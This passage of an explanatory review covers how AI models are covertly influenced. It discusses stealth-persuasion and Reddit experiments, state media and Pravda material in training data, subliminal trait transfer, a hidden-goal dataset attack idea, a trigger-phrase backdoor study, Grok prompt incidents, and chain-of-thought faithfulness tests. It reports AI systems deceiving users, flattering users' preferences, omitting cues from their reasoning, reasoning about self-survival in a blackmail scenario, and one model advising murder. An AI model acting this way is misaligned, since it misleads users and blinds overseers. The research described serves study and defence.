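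Secrecy probably didn't weaken the stealth chatbot either. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and the data were about 6.5 times as probable if the announcement had no effect as if it had one. A more likely explanation is that the stealth chatbot argued less, because it had to fit its case into an answer to some other question, whereas an open conversation is entirely about the case.

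The chat logs from an experiment like Kalla's could help to show whether stealth persuasion is weak or just rarely encountered. The stealth chatbot behaves exactly like the unmodified one until someone mentions the policy, so the people who mention it should be similar in both groups. Comparing only those people would show how well stealth persuasion works on someone who encounters it. A large difference between the groups would mean that it is rare rather than weak.

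Kalla's result is reassuring about elections, where what counts is the average over all users. He concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had already stressed in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that people must receive a message before they can accept it. The same reasoning is less reassuring about subjects that users raise themselves, such as what to buy.

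### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to try to persuade people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's users didn't know they were in an experiment. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over roughly four months. Some posed as people with invented personal histories, including a male survivor of sexual assault and a former surrogate mother.

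Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the AI accounts received 137 of them. According to the study documents, the AI accounts had success rates of up to 18%, compared with about 3% for human users.

These rates deserve little weight. The 137 deltas amount to less than 8% of the comments, so the 18% must be a share of something else, presumably discussions. The human baseline came from ordinary users who chose which posts to answer, so the two groups may have faced different audiences. The figures also come from an unreviewed draft, because the researchers abandoned the study after moderators and users protested.

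Reddit later authorised the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used in *How Far Did They Go?* to study how the accounts presented their identity and claimed authority. The comments can show these tactics, but not how many minds they changed.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that AI systems persuade people very well in studies, but that there is no evidence of this happening outside them. Such evidence would be hard to find if the persuasion were covert. The Zurich accounts operated for months, and the researchers contacted the moderators only after they had finished collecting data. The lack of known cases is therefore less reassuring than Kalla's experiment, which looked for an effect and had a control group.

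### Do warnings help?

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants beforehand that the suggestions would be biased, and told others about the bias immediately after they finished writing. Attitudes shifted just as much as they did without either message. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Naaman as saying "nothing helped".

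The experiment could have missed a warning that partly worked, though. If the 1,097 participants were spread evenly over four groups, each had about 270 people, and chance could easily produce a difference of 0.15 points between two of them. A warning that reduced a half-point shift by a quarter would have changed the result by only 0.125 points.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) also found a reduction of roughly a quarter, in a different setting. In the study, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT. Each participant held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. The chatbot was instructed to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

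Before the conversation, one group read nothing, and another read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and one of them also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, the chatbot lowered agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it lowered agreement by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%, and both warnings reduced it more than the general notice did. Among people who had agreed strongly with the misconception, 34% gave it up completely without a warning, compared with 22% after the strongest one.

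The strongest warning seems to have worked by making people argue, since participants who read it wrote more, and more argumentatively, than those who read none. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes the opposite pattern in studies where all participants talked to an AI but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and were easier to persuade, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind. People using an autocomplete tool have nobody to argue with, which may be another reason why warnings failed there.

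DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning is a poor model for protecting people from hidden influence, because the persuasion in their study was open and aimed at correcting mistakes. The warning therefore left people further from the expert consensus. The warning was also selective. Republicans read that Altman had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, while Democrats read that he had given a million dollars to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both statements are true, and someone who read both would have had trouble telling which side he was on. The warnings made people discount the chatbot's arguments by an amount unrelated to how biased those arguments were, which is the usual problem in correcting for an influence of unknown size.

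Naming the source without alleging a bias seems to do even less. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports on a study in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy arguments. Participants were told that an AI had written the text, that a human expert had, or nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by nearly 10 percentage points on average, with no meaningful difference between the labels, even though over 90% of those who saw a label believed it. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning before a conversation gave some protection.

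Ignoring the label can be reasonable, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. In *Just the Facts*, the AI was much less effective when it had to argue without evidence, which suggests that people were responding to the facts it gave them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, therefore treats this influence as persuasion rather than manipulation. But facts can still mislead when they are presented selectively, and readers can't tell from a "written by AI" label what the AI left out.

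### For whom, and for how long

Much of this evidence comes from paid participants in online studies, and most of the experiments were American. Within those samples, the effects don't seem to depend on a gullible minority that anyone could identify in advance. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats in how much the warnings reduced persuasion, and Qazinform reports similar responses to labels across parties and levels of education. Opinions about well-known candidates may be harder to move. In the election studies Vanguard describes, openly partisan chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, while opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten.

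The immediate effect of biased autocomplete on people who write about a subject with its help is reasonably well established. Two experiments with different models and topics found it, and their results fit a 2023 study by Naaman's group, though an independent replication would add more than another study from the same laboratory. How long the effect lasts is unknown. Duration matters less for sponsored recommendations, because the influence only has to last until the person chooses the book.

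Kalla's estimate is the most relevant evidence on how weeks of ordinary use affect political opinions, and it is close to zero. It covers one economic policy and a chatbot that did not raise the subject itself. People who consult an assistant about the same subject every day, such as their health or investments, would encounter a slant far more often than his participants probably did, and none of these experiments followed such people.

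## How influences enter an AI model unseen

In most of the experiments on AI assistants, the researchers gave the assistant its slant, so they knew what it was and could test its effect. People who use an ordinary chatbot don't know whether it has a slant, and the company that runs it may not know either. Who could notice a slant depends on whether it came from training, a web search or the system prompt.

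### State media in the training data

The first and longest stage of training, *pretraining*, uses far more text than anyone could read. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. A government that controls its country's press therefore shapes much of the text models use to learn about that country, whether or not it has AI in mind. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traces this route in six studies, five of which concern China.

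The first study looked for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, an open collection of training text drawn from Common Crawl. The researchers compared 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and about 200,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They counted a match when two documents shared many five-word sequences. About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

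Waight and colleagues point out that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but that comparison counts copies of state text wherever they appear and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copies of both, the ratio was 12 to 1. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all those sites would still have taken in most of the text.

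Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated text, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it completed the phrase almost word for word. The models completed 3% to nearly 10% of the phrases this way, at least as high a share as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. A model could guess an ending it had never seen, but the researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the others. This is good evidence that the models had seen the state-coordinated text, though it doesn't show that the text changed their answers.

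The third study was the only one in which the researchers changed the training data to see the effect. They started with Llama 2, an open Meta model trained on very little Chinese text, and trained copies of it on up to 64,000 more documents. One copy was given scripted news, another unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third ordinary Chinese web text. The researchers then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's answers.

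After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. All three kinds of text moved the answers in that direction, the scripted news most of all. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

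The experiment establishes cause and effect for that model. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, because the text a model is trained on last tends to influence it most, and here the state media came last. A commercial model would normally be trained on the same articles scattered among trillions of other words.

The fourth and fifth studies tested commercial models using only their answers. A model draws more heavily on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so any effect of Chinese state media should be stronger in those answers. The researchers asked the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that the judges couldn't tell which was which. Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese-language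 question 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. With an AI model as the judge, the figures for questions about China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These two studies are also experiments, but they vary the language of the question. They show that asking in Chinese causes a more favourable answer without showing why. People might write more warmly about their own country even with a free press, or the developers might have trained the models differently in the two languages.

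The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favoured the government, compared with answers to the same questions in English. The trend did not appear when the researchers used those languages to ask about the United States or China, so it can't be explained by some languages producing warmer answers about everything. But this is a correlation, and press freedom tends to go along with other things, such as wealth and how much text a country puts online.

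Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state media control best explains them all together. They make a strong case that commercial models are trained on state-coordinated text and that such text can shift a model's answers. Nobody knows how much of the gap between Chinese and English answers comes from this text, because finding out would require a commercial model trained without it.

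The models in the *Nature* paper were old by the time it appeared, so the team repeated its analyses on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and recent models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), the team reports that the findings held and that it has no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence AI models. This kind of influence also need not be sinister, since a smaller study by the same team suggests that models pick up countries' official vaccination schedules in much the same way.

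Anyone can search CulturaX, but only the developer can search a commercial model's training data, so outsiders have to rely on indirect tests. A user who asks a question in Chinese sees a fluent answer with no sign of where its phrasing came from. Someone who also asked in another language might notice a difference, but wouldn't know what caused it.

### Traits that spread through unrelated text

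After pretraining, developers *fine-tune* a model on a much smaller set of examples of how it should behave. Software can search ten thousand examples thoroughly, and people can read a good share of them, so an influence ought to be easier to catch here. But other AI models now write many of these examples, and Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that such examples can pass on a trait without ever mentioning it. They call this *subliminal learning*. A typical experiment goes as follows:

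1. The researchers give one copy of a model, the *teacher*, a system prompt telling it that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a second copy, the *student*, on thousands of the remaining lists. The student never receives the prompt about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

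In experiments with GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students also gave malicious answers when their teacher did, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. One student told a user who had had enough of their husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which Live Science used as the headline of its 2026 article.

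Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, can illustrate the effect. Its tendency to name owls equals *a*, and the number it writes equals *a* + *b*. Making the teacher favour owls raises *a* by 1, so the number it writes also rises by 1. A student with the same starting weights then trains to match that number. Training adjusts both weights because both affect the number, so *a* and *b* each rise by a half. The student's tendency to name owls has therefore risen by a half, even though it was trained only on a number.

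The general argument is similar. Write Δ for the change in the teacher's weights and J for a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. Near the starting point, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step to close that gap changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

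Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖².

The right-hand side is a positive number times a square, so it can't be negative. So if the teacher's change affects the training text at all, the student's first step goes at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the text is about.

The argument works because teacher and student start from the same weights and so share J. If a differently built student wrote the number *b* − *a*, it would match the teacher's higher number partly by lowering *a*, and would become less likely to name owls. This fits the finding that traits spread mainly between copies of the same model. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem covers only a first step close to the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps continue in the same direction, whereas real fine-tuning takes many steps.

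In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained a chatbot on ordinary sentences instead of numbers. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, with a system prompt telling it to love dolphins. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no dolphin-related words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases. This copy named dolphins as its favourite 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases written without the prompt.

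Next they gave the dolphin-loving teacher sentences that insulted dolphins, such as a remark about their bloated appearance. The teacher paraphrased these faithfully too, and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. The results for eagles were similar (11 points with unrelated sentences and 13 with insults). The effect was only 2 to 4 points for wolves, elephants and owls, and the result for owls could have been due to chance. No human checked the paraphrases systematically, though a third model flagged softened insults in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

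A reader of this training data would find thousands of accurate sentences about how unpleasant dolphins are, and would hardly guess that they make a model favour dolphins. The influence lies in small differences in wording across the whole dataset. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure such differences by comparing how probable a response is with the biased prompt and with neutral ones, which amounts to a likelihood ratio. Suppose a typical number list has a ratio of 1.01. An investigator could learn almost nothing from one list, but the ratios multiply, and over 10,000 lists their product is more than 10⁴³. The investigator could therefore be almost certain that a biased teacher wrote the dataset, but only with access to the teacher model and a good guess at its prompt.

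Testing the student's behaviour is also difficult, because the trait may change as it passes from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong's *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that in 75% of tests, training raised the probability of another answer more than that of the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could produce a student that shifted more towards green than towards emerald.

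Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small add-on. In their experiments with open models, the effect vanished when all the weights were trained. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. Wolves appeared in 50% of one student model's answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no effect from full fine-tuning in three open models.

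*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, reports that the effect requires neither LoRA nor a shared starting point. Its results may differ because its experiments used models that had only been pretrained, not finished chatbots. If it is right, traits can also spread in ways other than the one the theorem describes. Liu and colleagues did find that traits spread much less between different models than between copies of the same one. Outsiders can't easily settle whether the GPT-4.1 results depend on LoRA, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

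Companies that train a model on text from a copy or an earlier version of itself have the most reason to worry, and this practice is common. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science that he thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. He also described a possible attack in which someone gives a model a hidden goal, has it write a useful dataset and publishes the dataset. Anyone who fine-tuned the same model on that dataset might then pass the goal on. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each dataset and testing that model directly, which may help when the text itself shows no sign of the influence.

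### The Pravda network

Influence through web search should be easier to see, because chatbots usually link to the pages, which anyone can open. Researchers still disagree about how far one well-known campaign has succeeded.

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suggested that the network was "grooming" AI models by planting claims where they would end up in training data or search results.

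Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On one day in April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site.

| What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| NewsGuard: repeated a false claim from the network | 33% |
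| Alyukov and colleagues: supported a false claim | 5% |
| Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| Cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim | 1% |
| Cited a Pravda site, when asked about widely debunked claims | 0% |
| Cited a Pravda site, when asked about details found only in Pravda stories | 12.5% |

Part of the gap comes from differences in what each side counted. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that warned it was disinformation. They also say that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions, so nobody can check how it scored the answers.

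The choice of questions matters at least as much. All 34 citations came from ten narrow questions, five taken from NewsGuard's report and five based on very specific Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. By choosing different questions, a researcher could get a citation rate anywhere from 0% to 12.5% from the same chatbots on the same day. The search tool matters too. Almost all the citations came from Copilot, which cited a Pravda site in roughly three out of ten answers, while the other chatbots hardly ever did. These figures don't show how often ordinary users come across the network's claims, because nobody knows how often they ask such questions.

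Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search finds whatever else exists. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda citations would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. But a network that wanted to influence chatbots might well write about subjects nobody else covers, and its citations would then appear only in answers to questions about those subjects. The pattern is therefore about as probable under either explanation, and Alyukov and colleagues allow that someone may create a data void on purpose. Their audit does show that the chatbots rarely endorsed the claims, at least for these 13 questions. However, about a third of the answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing the claim presented it as one side of conflicting reports, which gives the site more credit than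 it deserves.

A company can fix a search problem by blocking the websites, but removing text that a model has already learned from is much harder. The Pravda network's articles are now in Common Crawl, an archive that many developers use. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found 37 English-language Pravda articles there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks this will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

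That is possible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. A monthly release of Common Crawl has about 2 billion pages, so 40,000 articles would make up 0.002% of it. The articles would also have to get through each developer's filters and then change the model's answers. DFRLab couldn't test this for Pravda, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained only on text up to December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

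DFRLab's tests on older material had mixed results. When given the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of the nearly 10,000 archived pages from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have learned from them without memorising them, since models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. Reproducing the RT article also doesn't mean that the model would present its claims as true.

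DFRLab also cites a 2025 study by Anthropic and two British institutes in which 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase. This is much easier than changing a model's opinion, because no other training text contradicted what the documents taught about the phrase. A false claim about Ukraine has to compete with all the other text about the war in the training data. It would have less competition on a subject that hardly anyone else covers.

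### Instructions from the company

The system prompt is the most direct way to influence a model's answers. A company can change it in minutes, in plain English, without retraining the model. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic.

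People noticed because Grok raised the subject in conversations about other things. An instruction that applied only when someone asked about South Africa would have been much harder to spot. The stealth chatbot in Kalla's experiment worked this way. If a company told its chatbot to mention the cost to poor families whenever someone asked about drinks taxes, the woman writing to her council would see a relevant and possibly true point, and have no reason to suspect an instruction.

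After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website that records every change to a file. Anthropic also publishes the prompts for its Claude apps. If the drinks-tax instruction appeared in a published prompt, anyone who looked could find it. They could also compare the model's answers with and without the instruction, if the company sells access to the model without its prompt.

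Reading a prompt isn't enough to tell which part of it affects a model's output. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and journalists who checked its public prompt found a new line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed the line but later blamed other instructions, including one telling Grok to reply in the tone of the post it was answering. The company said it had identified these instructions by experiment. Outsiders could see the new line in the public prompt, but they had to rely on xAI's account of what had caused the remarks.

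Readers of a published prompt also have to trust that it matches what the chatbot receives. People sometimes get a chatbot to recite its prompt, but this is only a rough check because the chatbot can make one up. And a published prompt covers only the AI company's own product. A bank or supermarket that builds a chatbot on the same model writes its own instructions, and its customers usually can't see them.

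## What AI models report about the influences on their answers

The woman writing to her council could ask the assistant why it brought up the cost to poor families. If the company displays the chain of thought, she could read that too. Either might reveal an instruction in the system prompt, if the model's account reflects what produced the answer. Researchers call this property *faithfulness*, and they can test for it by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it.

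### The hint experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that favours a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued option.
4. They count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the cue.

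The result is an acknowledgement rate:

acknowledgement rate = switches whose reasoning mentions the cue ÷ all switches to the cued option.

Suppose the model switches to the cued option on 150 of 500 questions, and its chain of thought mentions the professor in 60 of those cases. The cue influenced 30% of the answers, and the acknowledgement rate is 60/150, or 40%. In the other 90 cases, a reader would see an argument for the cued option and no sign that the professor influenced the answer.

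The cue may not have caused a few of those 90 switches, because models don't always give the same answer twice. If 15 of the 150 answers would have changed to C anyway, and none of those 15 chains mention the professor, the cue caused only 135 switches and the true rate is 44%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their cues was to put the correct option in the same position in every sample question at the start of the prompt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern, and gave other reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

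In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test, using six kinds of hint, to *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models don't seem to have omitted it for lack of room.

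### Twelve open models

Both of those models are now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar experiment on 12 *open-weight* reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all favouring a wrong answer. The share of answers the hints changed ranged, on average, from 20% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 45% for Qwen3.5-27B, and the models switched answers 10,276 times in total.

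Young measured acknowledgement of the hint in two ways. In the first, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, any chain of thought that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", counted as acknowledging the hint, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
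|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 36% | 69% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 54% | 97% |
| Hidden data attached to the question names this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| A leaked answer key has this answer | 79% | 88% |
| All hints | 70% | 83% |

The professor's row shows that the rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but the judge thought only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A model might note the opinion, work through the problem as though it didn't matter and arrive at the professor's answer anyway. A reader would then know that the model had seen the cue, but not that the cue had affected its answer.

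Rates also varied between models, from 40% to 90% on the stricter measure, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, or the model had changed between the two studies. A figure such as 25% or 75% is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hints and the rule for scoring them.

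These rates indicate how reassuring it is when a chain of thought doesn't cite the hint. Suppose that 5% of uninfluenced chains would also cite it. At the overall rate of 70%, a chain that doesn't cite the hint has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, which lowers the probability that the hint influenced the answer from 50% to 24%. For the hint about the model's own earlier answer, the ratio is about 0.68, and the probability falls only to 40%.

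Someone who reads only the final answer learns less about what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) uses much the same data to compare the thinking text with the final answer. In 55% of 10,506 cases, words related to the hint appeared only in the thinking text. They appeared in both the thinking text and the answer in 32% of cases, in neither in 12%, and only in the answer in fewer than 1%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 93% of thinking texts contained such words, but none of the 819 answers did.

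The 55% is probably too high. The keywords included ordinary words such as "consistent" and "source", and a thinking text of several thousand words may contain one of these by chance. For the hint about an earlier answer, the keywords appeared in roughly 83% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4 had found reliance on the hint in only 36%. The answers were also much shorter than the thinking texts, and the prompt had asked the model to choose one option, not to explain its choice. Even so, a user who saw only GPT-OSS-120B's answers could not have told which ones a hint had changed.

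Comparable figures for commercial models are scarce. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report results systematically in its safety framework reports.

### Cues about the user

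An assistant that can read someone's e-mail is more likely to find that person's political views there than a professor's opinion on a physics question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of what the user would like to hear. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material such as e-mails, notes and browsing history. It came either in the user's message or through a *tool*, a program the model calls to fetch information.

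Gema and colleagues looked for chains of thought that recorded a decision to tailor the answer, not just a mention of the user's views. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when it was stated, and less often when it came through a tool than in the user's message. The difference between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. The researchers also measured the share of all answers that matched the user's preference without any record of such a decision. In every model, this share was higher when the preference came through a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in this share by at most 7 points.

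A missing record here doesn't always mean a hidden influence. Each scenario appeared with both possible preferences, so a model that ignored the user's preference when taking a side would match it about half the time. Between 43% and 58% of answers did match, so some of those answers may not have been tailored to the user. If cues from tools had less effect on the answers, the models would also have had less influence to record.

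### Does leaving out the cue make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiment confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A model computes its answer in an enormous number of numerical steps, and any description in words has to leave out most of them. A description that doesn't mention the professor could still be correct about other things that determined the answer.

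Researchers first repeated the hint experiment with three small models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed because they didn't mention the hint. They then put the failed chains through other tests. One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the comparisons, and in up to 60% in one. In those cases the written reasoning had helped to produce the answer, even though it left out the hint.

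Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question 128 times, and estimated the chance that at least one of several chains of thought would mention the hint. With the professor hint, the chance over 16 attempts was about 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. More attempts hardly raised the chance when the hint was in hidden data or was a row of black squares marking the suggested answer.

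The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that mentioned the professor only 13% of the time would have an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). This would help an investigator who can ask 16 times, but a user normally reads one answer.

Barez and colleagues take the opposing view, that written reasoning isn't an explanation unless someone has checked it by other means. They require it to disclose the critical causes of the answer, though not every step of the computation. A hint that changed the model's answer is surely a critical cause. In one of their examples, a prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked backward from 4 to an intermediate value that would produce it.

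They also estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought rely on it as a true account of how a model works. Their only response to the objection that hint experiments overstate the problem is that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the experiments measure unfaithfulness correctly.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues think people should keep using them to monitor models. But whatever the omission is called, it matters to someone looking for a hidden influence. The woman wants to know about the instruction in the system prompt, and reasoning that leaves it out doesn't help her much, even if the rest describes real steps.

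### How a cue can bias reasoning without appearing in it

If a chain of thought doesn't mention the hint but does affect the answer, the hint may work by changing what the model writes along the way. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this with a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and the professor hint:

1. They asked each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common.
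2. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.
3. They cut it off after the first sentence, attached that sentence to the question without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times.
4. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The more of the biased reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, even though the hint itself was gone. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. At each point the model can recall one fact or another, or go back and check a step, and the hint slightly changes how likely each of these is. These models often write "Wait" when they begin to reconsider, and they wrote it 30% less often when there was a hint.

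Someone looking for a faulty step in one of these chains would probably not find one, since each sentence was plausible enough that the model did not immediately backtrack when it continued without the hint. The 40 cases are too few and too carefully selected to indicate how common this is. They support Zaman and Srivastava's claim that written reasoning can carry an influence it doesn't mention, but also show why reading the reasoning might not reveal that influence.

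A chain of thought can also contain reasons that made little difference. In a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, four models wrote sentences about the importance of their own survival. Macar and colleagues kept regenerating the reasoning until such sentences no longer appeared, and the models' decisions hardly changed.

### Training models to mention cues

Developers can train models to report cues more often. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) ask a model the same question with and without a cue. A second model reads the first model's chain of thought from when the cue was present and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state whether the cue affected the answer, and the researchers train it on the rewritten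 text.

Their score combines the share of influenced answers that the second model catches (hits) with the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags (false alarms):

score = √(hits × (1 − false alarms)).

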